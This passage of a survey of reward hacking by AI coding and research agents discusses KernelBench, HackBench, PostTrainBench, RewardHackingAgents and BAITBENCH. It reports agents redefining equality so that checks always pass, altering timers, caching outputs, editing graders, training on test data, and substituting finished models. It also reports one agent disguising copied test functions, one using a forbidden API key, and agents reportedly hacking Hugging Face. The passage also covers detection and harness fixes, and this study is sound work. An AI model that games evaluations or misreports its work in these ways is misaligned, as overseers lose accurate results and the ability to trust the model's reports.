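In another case, o3 tampered with the evaluator's comparison of the two outputs. It returned a small object with the right shape and data type, and redefined equality so that the object would count as equal to anything. The comparison therefore always passed. According to o3's explanation of the code, this avoids the slow computation entirely and takes about 0 milliseconds.

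METR asked o3 ten times whether the plan in the Triton case followed the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. The AI Scientist's extended timeout is different because the agent may have seen that edit as a normal repair. METR acknowledges that a model might treat such tests as a game in which unconventional solutions are welcome. Even so, o3 could tell that its program was not the fast kernel the user wanted. It also described the shortcut in plain English in its code comments, which made the cheating easy to confirm once somebody looked.

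### KernelBench v0.1 and the limits of the hardware

KernelBench's developers published a revised version after these episodes. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists four common ways in which models game the benchmark:

- The model writes no CUDA code and calls PyTorch or another existing library.
- It writes a CUDA kernel but never runs it, and gets the answer from simpler code.
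- The kernel computes nothing and picks up the reference answer from reused memory.
- The harness synchronises at the wrong point, or times one stream while the work runs on another.

The first two differ from the others because the measured time may be accurate. The model has skipped its task of writing a kernel, and an evaluator that checks only speed and correctness cannot detect this. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) reports several variants that appeared during training, including kernels whose output the program ignores and kernels that change nothing. The researchers looked for them with a language model judge and with reachability analysis, which traces which parts of a program can run.

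The developers also changed the tasks. Dozens of the original problems finished in a few millionths of a second on an H100, an NVIDIA data-centre GPU. Launching a kernel can take longer than such a short computation, which makes good and bad kernels hard to tell apart. The developers enlarged the problems so that most take between 1 and 15 milliseconds. For example, ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, went from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds. The developers also repaired tasks with constant outputs, such as those that apply softmax to a single value, and added a tool, off by default, that draws test inputs from a mixture of distributions.

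Their most useful check requires no knowledge of how a kernel might cheat. Any kernel must perform a certain number of arithmetic operations and move a certain amount of data, and the hardware has a maximum speed for each. The minimum running time is

t_min = max(operations ÷ peak arithmetic speed, bytes moved ÷ peak memory speed)

The formula takes the larger of the two because a GPU can compute and move data at the same time. The developers work through an example, multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices on an H100 in BF16, a format that stores each number in two bytes:

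- Arithmetic: 2 × 4,096³ is about 137 billion operations. At a peak of 990 trillion per second, they take at least 0.138 milliseconds.
- Memory: reading two matrices and writing one moves 3 × 4,096² × 2 bytes, or about 100 million bytes. At 3.35 trillion bytes per second, that takes at least 0.03 milliseconds.

No kernel that does the full computation can therefore finish in less than 0.138 milliseconds. If PyTorch took 0.20 milliseconds (an invented figure), the largest possible speedup would be 0.20 ÷ 0.138, or about 1.45. An agent that reports a speedup of 10 is claiming a time of 0.02 milliseconds, which would require the chip to run at nearly seven times its peak speed, so researchers should look for the error before accepting the result.

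The bound is deliberately generous because it is calculated as if the chip worked at full capacity from start to finish, which real kernels do not achieve. The developers advise a closer look even at results that only come near the limit. Still, the bound catches only extreme cases. A kernel that does a third of its work outside the timed period may still have a plausible measured time. The bound also does not reveal a slow reference, since the diagonal-matrix kernel really was fast and its running time was physically possible.

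In rare cases, a legitimate kernel can also beat the calculated minimum time. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from NVIDIA, computes this minimum automatically for 235 problems. The calculation uses the size of the data but not its values, so it can miss savings from repeated or constant numbers. The benchmark would presumably flag the kernel that exploited the broken softmax task, even though that kernel's output was correct. *SOL-ExecBench* therefore treats a time below the minimum as a reason to inspect both the kernel and the calculated minimum.

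They also use the bound to replace speedup as the score. For a kernel with running time t_new and an optimised baseline with time t_b,

score = (t_b − t_min) ÷ [(t_new − t_min) + (t_b − t_min)]

A kernel that matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the physical minimum running time scores 1. If the minimum is 50 microseconds and the baseline is 100, a kernel that takes 60 microseconds scores 50 ÷ (10 + 50), or 0.83. This score fixes a weakness of speedup, which has no upper limit and rewards agents when the baseline is slow. In the NVIDIA tests, speedup over PyTorch had almost no correlation with how close a kernel came to the hardware limit.

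### Kernel-writing agents in 2026

Lin and colleagues also counted how often their own agents tried to cheat. Their harness and a language-model judge rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total:

| Method | How it lowers the measured time | Submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Lower precision | Computes with shorter, less exact numbers and converts the result back | 259 |
| Altered timing functions | Replaces the code that reports elapsed time | 134 |
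| Hidden streams | Runs the work where the timer does not look | 100 |
| Cached output | Computes once, then returns the stored answer on every timed run | 67 |
| Other | Includes background threads and kernels that stop computing after the first check | 29 |

The total depends heavily on the first row, and without it the rate is about 8%. Calculating with fewer digits is a normal optimisation when the result stays accurate enough, and Lin and colleagues permit it if the output meets a tight tolerance. The count includes only what the checks caught. The submissions were also not independent, since agents in later rounds could build on earlier solutions that had passed the checks.

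Some entries may not have been attempts to cheat. In one, the agent recorded a sequence of GPU operations for later replay. The first pass computed and stored the right answer, but the recording missed the kernel because the agent had launched it on a different stream. Each timed replay then did nothing, leaving the correct output from the first pass in place. Lin and colleagues class this as a particularly sophisticated exploit, but a programmer who mishandled streams could produce the same false speedup by mistake.

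A harness usually repeats each run with the same inputs to get a stable time, so an agent can cache the result of the first run and return it in later ones. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) describes agents that reported implausibly large speedups in this way. In response, the researchers told every agent in its first prompt not to cache by input or reuse buffers between runs. Such rules make clear what is allowed, but METR found that telling o3 not to cheat had little effect. Lin and colleagues instead changed the harness so that it copies the inputs to a new memory address before every timed run, clears the GPU's cache and checks that the timing functions are still the originals.

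Zhang and colleagues, at Meta and Stanford, studied how much of the apparent progress on KernelBench remains under better measurement. They gave seven models one prompt per task, with no chance to revise, and kept the fastest correct kernel from five attempts. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had an average speedup of 1.43 under the standard rules. After two corrections, the speedup fell to 0.88, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average.

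One correction dealt with cheating. For the ReLU task, GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that checked whether the input had the same shape as the test data and, if so, returned it unchanged. The test data contained no negative numbers, so the unchanged input was the right answer, and the kernel was credited with a 374-fold speedup. For any other shape it ran a correct ReLU kernel, so testing with different shapes would have missed the trick. Zhang and colleagues instead kept the shapes and multiplied the input values by 3, 0.01 and −1. The negative inputs exposed most of the shortcuts.

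Zhang and colleagues' other correction was to turn on TF32 in the reference. This mode, available on recent NVIDIA GPUs, makes matrix multiplication up to eight times faster but slightly less precise. PyTorch users can turn it on with one line of code. The standard KernelBench reference leaves it off, so a model could get a large speedup just by using it.

Most of the false progress in this study came from the reference that the benchmark's designers chose, rather than from cheating. On the harder tasks that combine several operations, the fairer reference cut GPT-5.5's average from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden tests lowered it only slightly further, to 0.85. The hidden tests mattered more on single operations, where they cut the average from 1.37 to 1.17 before the fairer reference lowered it to 0.90.

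The models can still write fast kernels. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the test in BF16, where PyTorch uses the fast hardware by default, GPT-5.5 averaged a speedup of 1.63 on the combined operations. The study provides little evidence about agents that can time their code and try again, which probably write better kernels and have more opportunities to find loopholes.

Even the corrected tests let some cheating through. Two language models reviewed the 453 kernels that still beat PyTorch, and both flagged the same six. The researchers found that four of these were hacks and two were legitimate. Old results need the same scrutiny. Sakana's public archive still offers about 30,000 kernels from the original project, and *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) uses it for comparison. For each of 59 problems, the researchers took the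 fastest kernel marked correct, rejected it if a reviewing model found gaming or plain PyTorch code, and tried the next fastest until one passed or none remained.

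## Changing the evaluator, the test conditions or the reported results

Most research scores measure quality rather than speed, such as a classifier's accuracy or how well a search system ranks documents. Such a score passes through several files before a researcher sees it, and an agent that can write to those files can raise the score without tampering with a timer.

### From saved outputs to a results file

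Suppose an agent's task is to improve an image classifier, and the researchers want its average accuracy over five training runs with different random seeds. A typical evaluation works like this:

1. The agent's code trains five models and saves each one's predictions for the test images.
2. The evaluator loads the predictions and the correct labels.
3. For each run, it divides the number of correct predictions by the number of images.
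4. It averages the five accuracies and writes the average to a results file.
5. The harness reads the file and records the number as the agent's score.

An agent with write access to the whole folder can interfere at any point in this process. Before step 1 it can add the test images to the training data, or skip the training and copy the labels into the predictions file. It can replace the test set with an easier one, change the accuracy formula, or drop the worst runs from the average. The crudest method is to type a good number into the results file. The harness receives only the number in that file, so it cannot distinguish any of these changes from an improvement in the classifier.

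Some of the edits are tiny. Suppose the five accuracies are 69.2%, 70.1%, 70.7%, 71.4% and 72.6% (invented figures), with a mean of 70.8%. If the agent changes `mean` to `max` in the evaluator, the score rises to 72.6%, a gain of 1.8 percentage points with no change to the classifier. The comparison with the baseline also becomes unfair, because the baseline's score is still a mean.

### The HackBench taxonomy

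In October 2026 Li and colleagues sorted this kind of behaviour into eight categories for HackBench, a benchmark that tests whether language models can find gaming in the full record, or trajectory, of a research agent's work. Their examples come from two collections of machine-learning research tasks, ResearchGym and AutoLab:

| Category | What the agent does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Creates fake or duplicated results | Writes result files that report a perfect retrieval score |
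| Grader hijack | Alters the evaluation code or something it depends on | Edits the grader to keep the best seed instead of the mean |
| Label leakage | Uses held-out data to train, choose or run a model | Adds the test set to the training data, repeated up to ten times |
| Omission | Leaves unfavourable results out of the report | Reports the best checkpoint instead of the required final one |
| Synthetic substitution | Swaps in easier data, an easier model or an easier evaluation | Replaces the required evaluation model with a smaller one and rewrites the metric |
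| Skipping the work | Submits something trivial or recycled | Presents stored predictions from earlier methods as a new method |
| Overfitting | Exploits known properties of the test data | Forces predictions to match the test set's balance of classes |
| Measurement exploit | Exploits what the scoring function measures | Returns dummy tokens while a benchmark measures the speed of a language model |

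The categories overlap. An agent has to edit the evaluator to keep the best seed, but it can report its best checkpoint by submitting a different file. The accuracies are real in both cases. A researcher who rescored the chosen checkpoint would get the same result, and would notice the problem only if they knew which checkpoint the task required.

In the measurement exploit, the evaluator was intact and its arithmetic was correct. It measured how many tokens (pieces of text) the system produced per second, and it counted dummy tokens the same as useful ones. The score rose 47%, from 844 to 1,238 tokens per second. A system that skips the work can also leave the evaluator intact. The score may accurately describe the recycled predictions, but the claim that a new method produced them is false.

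HackBench cannot show how common this gaming is, because all 169 of its trajectories contain gaming and only 41 contain gaming that agents did of their own accord. For the other 128, a language model inserted the offending commands into an existing trajectory and adjusted the later outputs to fit. Li and colleagues did this because, in their early experiments, agents rarely gamed the score when the instructions prohibited it, and did so in only a few ways, such as fabrication and picking favourable seeds. The gaming is also easy to overlook. The median trajectory has 264 commands, of which one is part of the hack, and every monitoring model they tested missed some cases.

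One of the benchmark's 13 tasks is based on Jiaxin Wen's 2026 project on automated weak-to-strong research. In weak-to-strong training, a strong model learns from the imperfect labels of a weaker one. Label leakage would be especially damaging in this task because the purpose is to find out how well a model can do without correct labels. An agent that found the correct labels and trained on them could report an excellent result that was useless for the research question.

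### Contaminated data and substituted models in PostTrainBench

Better evidence of unprompted gaming comes from *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for post-training, the stage that turns a base model, which only continues text, into a useful assistant. Each agent was given one of four small base models, one of seven target benchmarks and ten hours on a single H100 GPU. The agent could search the web and train the model by any method, but it was not allowed to train on the benchmark's test data, modify the evaluation code or submit a different model. A language-model judge checked each run for violations, and a run that failed received the untrained base model's score.

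An agent could score much higher by breaking the rule on substitution. The base models averaged 7.5%, and the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, raised that to 23.2%. The developers' own instruction-tuned models, which anyone can download, averaged 51.1%. In one run, Kimi K2.5 submitted the developer's finished version of Qwen3-1.7B after its own attempts to train the model had produced garbage. It explained this in a comment in its script.

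Training on test material was more common. Rank and colleagues counted 23 contamination flags across five agents, and the methods ranged from blatant to subtle:

- MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions of GPQA, a science benchmark, and repeated them ten times. Its code comment gave the purpose as overfitting to GPQA.
- Claude Opus 4.6 put test questions into its training script as "synthetic" examples. One comment identified two of them as exact samples from BFCL, a benchmark of whether models can call software functions correctly.
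- Opus 4.6 also looked up which numbered BFCL questions its model had failed and generated training data aimed at those failures. Kimi K2.5 read the grading criteria of a health benchmark and wrote training data to match.
- Opus 4.6 trained on a public dataset that contains problems derived from HumanEval, a programming benchmark.

In one case Opus 4.6 added `_custom` to the names of copied functions and left their logic, descriptions and tests unchanged. Rank and colleagues interpret this as an attempt to hide the copying. The renamed functions would have passed a simple filter that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote in a different run, which discarded training examples containing any of more than 70 known HumanEval function names.

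Opus 4.6 received 12 of the 23 flags, in 84 runs. It was also the highest-scoring agent, so Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat. That may be true, but the evidence here is weak, because the second-highest scorer, Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 21.6% and had no flags. These agents are also no longer the latest. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

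The benchmark's team later re-audited its leaderboard, and in July 2026 announced a version hardened against reward hacking. According to Li and colleagues, the re-audit followed the discovery that agents had built training data around held-out test items, trained on the output of external models, and submitted instruction-tuned models in place of their assigned base model. The original judge already checked for contaminated data and substituted models, so the need for a second audit suggests that it missed some cases. The March scores should therefore be treated as provisional, even though the team penalised the runs it caught.

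The paper's most striking success is GPT-5.1 Codex Max training Gemma-3-4B to 89% on BFCL, compared with 67% for Google's own instruction-tuned version. In other runs, the same agent repeatedly trained on BFCL test data. The 89% run must have passed the judge, or it would have received the base score, but the result still needs to be checked with questions the agent could not have found online.

### How often agents edit an evaluator they can reach

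PostTrainBench runs its own evaluation of the submitted model, so an agent gains little by editing its copy of the evaluator. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) studies a more vulnerable setup, where the evaluator is in the agent's folder and its output is the official score.

The three tasks were predicting credit risk, classifying images and judging the sentiment of sentences. In each run, the agent received a fresh folder containing the data, a training script and an evaluation script, and could propose edits to any of the files. The harness applied the edits and ran both scripts. It logged every file the training code read and detected changes to the evaluator by comparing its digital fingerprint with that of the original. When the evaluator was locked, the harness computed the official score with a clean copy stored elsewhere.

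Atinafu and Cohen did not count a difference between the reported and the trusted score as gaming by itself. They found such differences in control runs where the agent changed nothing (7 of 120 runs with one model and 4 of 120 with the other) and recorded them as inconclusive. Their detectors produced no false alarms in the control runs.

They then tested four levels of protection, first with a scripted attacker that always tried both to alter the evaluator and to read the test data, and then with ordinary agents whose prompt simply asked them to improve the metric:

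| What the harness protected | Scripted evaluator edits that worked | Scripted data leaks that worked | Ordinary agents' runs with a compromised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| The evaluator | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| The test data | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 0% |

As expected, each lock stopped the scripted attack it was built for and did not stop the other. The ordinary agents tried to change the evaluator in half of their runs but never tried to read the test data during training, so locking the evaluator was enough to bring their rate to zero. When the evaluator was open to changes, reported scores were often well above the trusted ones, so not all of these edits were harmless.

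The 50% figure is nonetheless a poor estimate of what a current research agent would do. The models were TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, and an old Qwen model with 7 billion. Models this weak may well edit an evaluation script because they misunderstood the task, and any edit counted as an attempt, whatever its purpose. The figure also pools the results of two agents, and it would be 50% if one edited the evaluator every time and the other never did. The absence of leaks is uncertain too, because the file log could miss data read by a separate process started by the training code.

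The finding about the lock is more reliable because it does not depend on why the agents made their edits. If the official score comes from a clean copy, changes to the agent's copy cannot affect it. Full protection added about 2% to the median running time in the control runs. With ordinary agents, locking the evaluator added roughly 25–31%, which Atinafu and Cohen attribute to the extra evaluations and checks that those agents triggered.

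### Clever shortcuts and cheating

Li and colleagues distinguish accomplishing the task from subverting the measurement. They count genuine trial and error, the use of pretrained models and savings in computing time as legitimate, provided the agent still does the real task. They add that nobody can judge this from the score alone, because it depends on how the agent achieved the score.

This works well for fabricated results but is harder to apply when people disagree about what the real task is. For example, starting from a pretrained model is good practice in most machine-learning projects, but an agent that submits someone else's trained model in PostTrainBench has avoided the only thing the benchmark measures.

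It also helps to judge a score's validity separately from the agent's conduct. In one episode, GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained three of the four base models on a portion of the BFCL data that is available online and labelled "train" but contains the test questions. Rank and colleagues call this reward hacking, though they note that the agent often failed to recognise what the data was. The scores were worthless as a measure of function calling. But a human researcher in a hurry could easily have trusted the same label, and it would be unfair to call that person a cheat.

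In the other episode, the agent broke a rule it had earlier acknowledged. The organisers had supplied an OpenAI access key for running the evaluation and had forbidden any other use. About two and a half hours into the run, the agent noted that it was not allowed to use the key to generate training data. Around hour seven, after several failed rounds of training, it did so anyway. Rank and colleagues think the rule had probably dropped out of the model's context, the limited amount of text it can process at once. Training on a stronger model's output is a standard technique, so the agent's model may have genuinely improved, but its score would still have been unfair to agents that followed the rule.

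The training data aimed at particular test failures is harder to judge than either of these. Engineers routinely study a model's mistakes and collect examples to correct them. They are supposed to use a separate validation set for this, since a test set that has guided the training no longer measures how well the model handles new questions. But PostTrainBench agents could run the target benchmark as they worked, and an agent that used it only to choose between two training runs was already basing training decisions on the test. Writing new examples for question 69 is a much stronger form of the same thing. Most researchers would say that it is unacceptable, though they might struggle to say exactly where acceptable use of the test ends.

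Other benchmarks draw the line around reward hacking in different places. In BAITBENCH, Prasad and colleagues told their judges that reading the test labels was not reward hacking if the submitted solution did not exploit them, although the agents' instructions restricted the use of those labels. *LeakBench* (2026) audits agents that build clinical prediction models for leaks of information that would not be available when a doctor needed the prediction. It treats failure to follow an instruction as the strongest signal of reward hacking and distinguishes this from a badly specified objective. Agents with leaks scored about 0.45 on a measure of predictive accuracy, compared with 0.25 to 0.33 for sound ones, and the whole difference came from the leak. A hospital that relied on such a model would have the same problem whether or not anyone had told the agent to avoid leaks.

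Clear instructions make an agent's conduct easier to judge and sometimes change it. In early PostTrainBench trials, which used simpler prompts, a Codex agent altered the evaluation framework to inflate its scores, and Claude downloaded an instruction-tuned model instead of training the base model. Rank and colleagues then tightened the prompts and added the judge. In a later run, Claude noticed that the instruction-tuned version of its assigned model was good at calling functions, but it reread the instructions and went back to the base model.

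Terminal-Bench is a public benchmark for agents that work through a computer's command line. On its leaderboard, an attempt scores zero if the model exploits a loophole to complete a task without showing the intended ability, most often by finding the solution online. The organisers treat "cheating" as a separate offence, for which they remove the entire submission and decide whether the organisation behind it may submit again. Scoring an attempt zero does not require them to judge what the model intended, which seems right for a leaderboard whose main purpose is to report accurate scores.

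METR (2026) describes an extreme case from July 2026, in which OpenAI agents pursuing a test score went well outside the test and coordinated a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Most disputes are far smaller and concern technical details. Li and colleagues cite METR's tests on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a target loss in the least time. Some agents stopped training the moment the loss reached the target. Measured loss fluctuates, so such a run may miss the target when repeated, even though stopping there seems to meet the contest's goal. Other agents froze the model's weights. METR needed the contest's human maintainer to separate these brittle gains from legitimate optimisation.

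## Gains that vanish on fresh data or in repeated runs

An agent can report false progress even when the evaluator is intact and every number in the results file is accurate. If it always keeps the highest-scoring solution, it selects for data leaks and lucky runs as well as real improvements. Gains from a leak disappear when researchers test the solution on fresh data, and gains from luck disappear when they repeat the run.

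### Planted leaks in BAITBENCH

BAITBENCH, the benchmark from Prasad and colleagues, measures how often agents exploit a leak they are free to ignore. Each agent gets training data, a public test set and a read-only evaluator, and tries to improve the public score in a loop modelled on Karpathy's *autoresearch*. Prasad and colleagues score the final solution on held-out data the agent never sees.

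The benchmark has three kinds of task:

- The entity-overlap task uses the offsets described earlier, one for each user or device. Each user or device contributes four rows to the training data and one to the public test set.
- In the near-duplicate task, every public test row has four almost identical copies in the training data, with exactly the same target value.
- In the no-signal task, the labels are coin flips. The best honest accuracy is 50%, and a good agent would report that there is nothing to learn.

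The entity-overlap shortcut cuts the error on the public test by about a third. The learnable pattern accounts for about 40% of the variance in the target, the offset for another 40% and noise for the remaining 20%. If the target has a standard deviation of 1, a perfect model that doesn't use the shortcut has a typical error of √0.6, or 0.77. An agent that averages each entity's four training values also captures the offset. Its remaining error comes from the noise in the test row (0.2) and in the average (0.2 ÷ 4), so its typical error is √0.25, or 0.5.

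Prasad and colleagues gave seven agents about 180 runs each. In half of the runs they added a validity rule to the prompt, which said that a gain from leakage, duplication or entity overlap did not count as a success. Two language models then judged whether each final solution was reward hacking. The table averages their verdicts:

| Agent | All runs | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
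| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.1% | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.4% | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 65.3% | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.2% | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.3% | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.0% | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.8% | 20.5% | 21.1% |
| Overall | 57.1% | 60.2% | 54.0% |

Kimi's low rate is misleading because more than half of its runs recorded no experiments. Among the runs that recorded at least one, the rate was 46.8%. The kind of task mattered more than the agent. The judges found reward hacking in 82.5% of entity-overlap runs and 72.5% of near-duplicate runs, but in only 16.3% of no-signal runs.

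The exploits were worth little on held-out data. In the two tasks with a numerical target, error was higher on held-out data than on public data by a median of 1.005 for solutions judged to be hacking and 0.012 for the others. In the no-signal task, accuracy fell by a median of 25 percentage points for hacked solutions and half a point for the rest. These gaps confirm that the gains reported for the hacked solutions were false, but they are not independent evidence for the judges' verdicts, because the judges saw the held-out scores before deciding.

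The validity rule lowered the overall rate by only 6.2 points, and most of that came from GPT-5.4. Prasad and colleagues also compared 552 matched pairs of runs that differed only in whether the prompt contained the rule. In 282 pairs, the agent exploited the leak both times. The rule did change how agents wrote about these exploits. The share that presented the shortcut as a success fell from 56% to 37%, and the share that called it invalid but submitted it anyway rose from 10% to 27%. In a smaller test, also asking agents to label each experiment as valid, invalid or unsure made no clear difference.

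The 57.1% figure needs careful interpretation because the judges could count a solution as reward hacking even if ordinary optimisation had led the agent to rely on the leak. In the near-duplicate task, an honest analyst could easily rely on the leak too. The duplicates are unmarked, and a nearest-neighbour model, which predicts from the most similar training rows, would use them automatically.

A separate check of the agents' writing gives lower figures for deliberate gaming. Both judges flagged 681 of the 1,258 runs. In 404 of those (32% of all runs), the agent identified the specific shortcut or questioned the method's validity. This count includes agents that noticed the pattern and thought it was fair to use. In 113 runs (9%), the agent explicitly called the method invalid or questionable. That count misses any agent that knew the method was invalid but did not write it down.

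Human reviewers agreed with each judge in only 19 of 25 cases, although the researchers had deliberately chosen difficult ones. The data are synthetic and every numerical task contains a strong leak, so the rates do not measure how often agents exploit leaks in ordinary research. Prasad and colleagues had first run the original autoresearch with five agents and seen no clear cheating, even after they set impossible targets and told the agents that a funding demonstration depended on the results. They suggest that a task this open-ended always leaves the agent another legitimate setting to adjust.

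### When a visible gain does not carry over

Planted leaks make it easy to tell which gains are false. In ordinary software work, researchers can instead compare an agent's results on the narrow test it sees with its results on a broader, hidden test. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a 2026 workshop study from the company Weco AI, makes this comparison for agents that repeatedly rewrite code to raise a score. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) reprints the study alongside a larger one.

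The first study used 43 tasks from KernelBench and 10 from ALE-Bench, a set of hard scheduling, packing and routing problems. For each KernelBench task, the agent saw how fast its kernel ran in isolation, while the hidden test ran the kernel inside a complete model and measured the model's training speed. On ALE-Bench, the agent saw its score on some of the test cases, and the hidden test used all of them. Three models, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 Codex and Claude Opus 4.5, each had 100 steps per task.

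In 73.8% of the KernelBench optimisations and 46.8% of those on ALE-Bench, the visible score improved but the hidden one did not. On KernelBench, the gap between the share of tasks with a visible gain and the share with a real gain grew with longer searches, from 26.4 percentage points after ten steps to 57.8 after 100. One would expect this if the agents found most of the real improvements early and then kept selecting changes that exploited quirks of the visible test.

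Zhao and colleagues call all of these cases reward hacking, which is too strong. A kernel can be genuinely faster and still make no measurable difference to training. If an operation takes a share p of the total time and the agent makes it s times faster, the whole program speeds up by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − p + p ÷ s).

If an operation takes 2% of the running time and becomes 1.5 times faster, the overall speedup is 1.007. Timing noise could hide this 0.7% gain, and the study counts any speedup of 1 or less on the hidden test as hacking, so a real improvement could be counted as hacking. The study also counts kernels that fail the hidden test altogether, for instance because they do not support the calculations needed in training. Those failures are more serious, but they may come from an agent that optimised exactly what it was shown.

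To reduce reward hacking, the researchers sometimes interrupted the search and asked the model to review its own history for signs of it. When they did this after every visible improvement, the reward hacking rate fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on KernelBench but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on ALE-Bench. A later study, *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), reused the KernelBench design to test agents that rewrite their own tools and instructions. Reward hacking became less common over successive versions of the agents, even though the selection process never measured it.

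*SpecBench* applies the same idea to 30 larger programming tasks, from a small file parser to an operating system. The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the hidden tests combine them. Most agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their hidden scores varied widely. For every tenfold increase in program size, the gap between visible and hidden scores in the worst tenth of runs grew by about 27 points, though program size explains only about a fifth of the variation.

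Two C compilers from Zhao and colleagues show that a gap between visible and hidden test scores is not enough to identify cheating. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that recognised the test programs and looked up their answers. The other, CCC, was a working compiler from a project with human guidance, and it had passed a standard suite of more than 900 programs. It scored 97.8% on the visible tests and 83.3% on the hidden ones, and almost all of the difference arose because it accepted invalid programs that a compiler should reject. The standard suite contained only valid programs, so nobody had checked for this.

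### Why the best of many noisy results looks too good

An agent can also produce false gains from perfectly clean data, because it compares noisy measurements and keeps the best. Suppose it tries k variants that are all exactly as good as the baseline. Each measured gain is σZ, where σ is the standard deviation of the measurement error and Z is a random draw from the standard normal distribution. The agent reports the largest gain, which on average is

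σ × κ(k), where κ(k) = E[max(Z₁, …, Zₖ)].

Let Φ(z) be the probability that one draw is below z. If the draws are independent, the probability that all k are below z is Φ(z)ᵏ. This shrinks towards zero as k grows, however large z is, so a long enough search will eventually produce a gain of any size. Differentiating Φ(z)ᵏ gives the distribution of the largest draw, and its mean is

κ(k) = ∫ z × k × φ(z) × Φ(z)ᵏ⁻¹ dz,

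where φ is the normal density. A simple bound shows how slowly this mean increases. For any positive t,

exp(t × κ(k)) ≤ E[exp(t × max Z)] ≤ k × exp(t²/2).

The first step is Jensen's inequality, and the second replaces the largest of k positive terms with their sum. Taking logarithms gives κ(k) ≤ (ln k)/t + t/2. The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2 ln k), so κ(k) ≤ √(2 ln k). Hu and Tang (2026) warn in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* that the bound is a poor estimate for small searches. For four variants it gives 1.67, but the true value is 1.03.

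Now suppose an agent is trying to speed up a training program whose measured running time varies by 0.3% from run to run (an assumed figure). If the agent averages m runs of each variant, the error falls to 0.3% ÷ √m. None of the variants is any faster than the baseline, yet the best one appears to be:

| Variants tried | κ(k) | Apparent gain, one run each | Apparent gain, eight runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
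| 4 | 1.03 | 0.31% | 0.11% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46% | 0.16% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75% | 0.27% |
| 650 | 3.1 | 0.93% | 0.33% |

With 650 variants, the best looks about 0.9% faster after one run each and 0.3% faster after eight. The extra runs reduce the false gain but cannot remove it, because the agent still picks the variant with the highest average. An unbiased estimate requires running the winner again and ignoring the runs used to select it.

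Real data follow the formula closely. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) measured the effect of training the same classifier with several random seeds and reporting the best result. Choosing the best of ten seeds raised AUC, a measure of how well a classifier ranks cases, by 0.016 on average, and choosing the best of 100 raised it by 0.026. The second gain is 1.6 times the first, as the values of κ(k) in the table predict. The effect shrinks as datasets grow and nearly disappears at about 5,000 rows.

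The smallest version of BAITBENCH's no-signal task, which has only 20 rows in its public test set, shows the same effect. A model that guesses at random gets 50% of the rows right on average, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. If an agent tries 16 unrelated models, the best will score around 70% by luck.

In a useful search, some variants really are better. Let s be the standard deviation of their true gains. Hu and Tang's model implies that, when the errors are independent, only a fraction

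s² ÷ (s² + σ²)

of the winner's lead over the average variant is real. If s and σ are both 0.3%, the best of 650 variants will appear about 1.3% better than average, and only half of that will last. The agent has made real progress but reports twice as much.

Hu and Tang tested this on language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep a new version if it scores better on a small set of questions. With 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on 600 held-out questions. With 256, it was 1 to 5 points higher. In one experiment, the model started from instructions that already worked well. With 16 questions, the measured gains on two tasks were 12.5 and 14.1 points, but held-out accuracy fell by 2.2 points on the first and did not change on the second.

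A false gain can also misdirect the rest of the search, because later variants build on it. *AutoScientists* (2026), which describes a team of research agents that share their best program, calls this "champion pollution". Its system accepts a small improvement only if a second run with a different seed confirms it. Hu and Tang point out that a loop can get steadily worse while every accepted change appears to be a gain. If all the proposed changes are slightly harmful, the loop will still accept one whenever noise makes it look like a large enough improvement.

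A program can score well because it is a lucky implementation of an idea, and rerunning it does not remove that luck. In *The Implementation Lottery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had agents write several independent programs for the same idea. The best-scoring program beat fresh implementations by an average of about 0.4 percentage points of accuracy. That average is uncertain, and in one analysis almost all of the advantage came from a single task. Still, testing whether an idea works should include coding it again as well as rerunning the existing program.

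A drop in a repeated run does not always prove that the original result was lucky. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) compared an evolutionary search with random search. All three finalists from the evolutionary search scored lower on new seeds, as expected under selection from noise, but all three from the random search scored higher. The new seeds may have differed in difficulty, so a fair check has to run the baseline on the same seeds.

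### METR's NanoGPT speedrun study

Selection from noise matters most when real improvements are small. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) notes that near a strong baseline, the differences between candidates are often within the noise of the evaluation. The NanoGPT speedrun, for example, measures how long training takes to reach a loss of 3.28 on eight H100 GPUs. By March 2026 contestants had cut that time from about 45 minutes to 85.56 seconds, mostly through many small changes.

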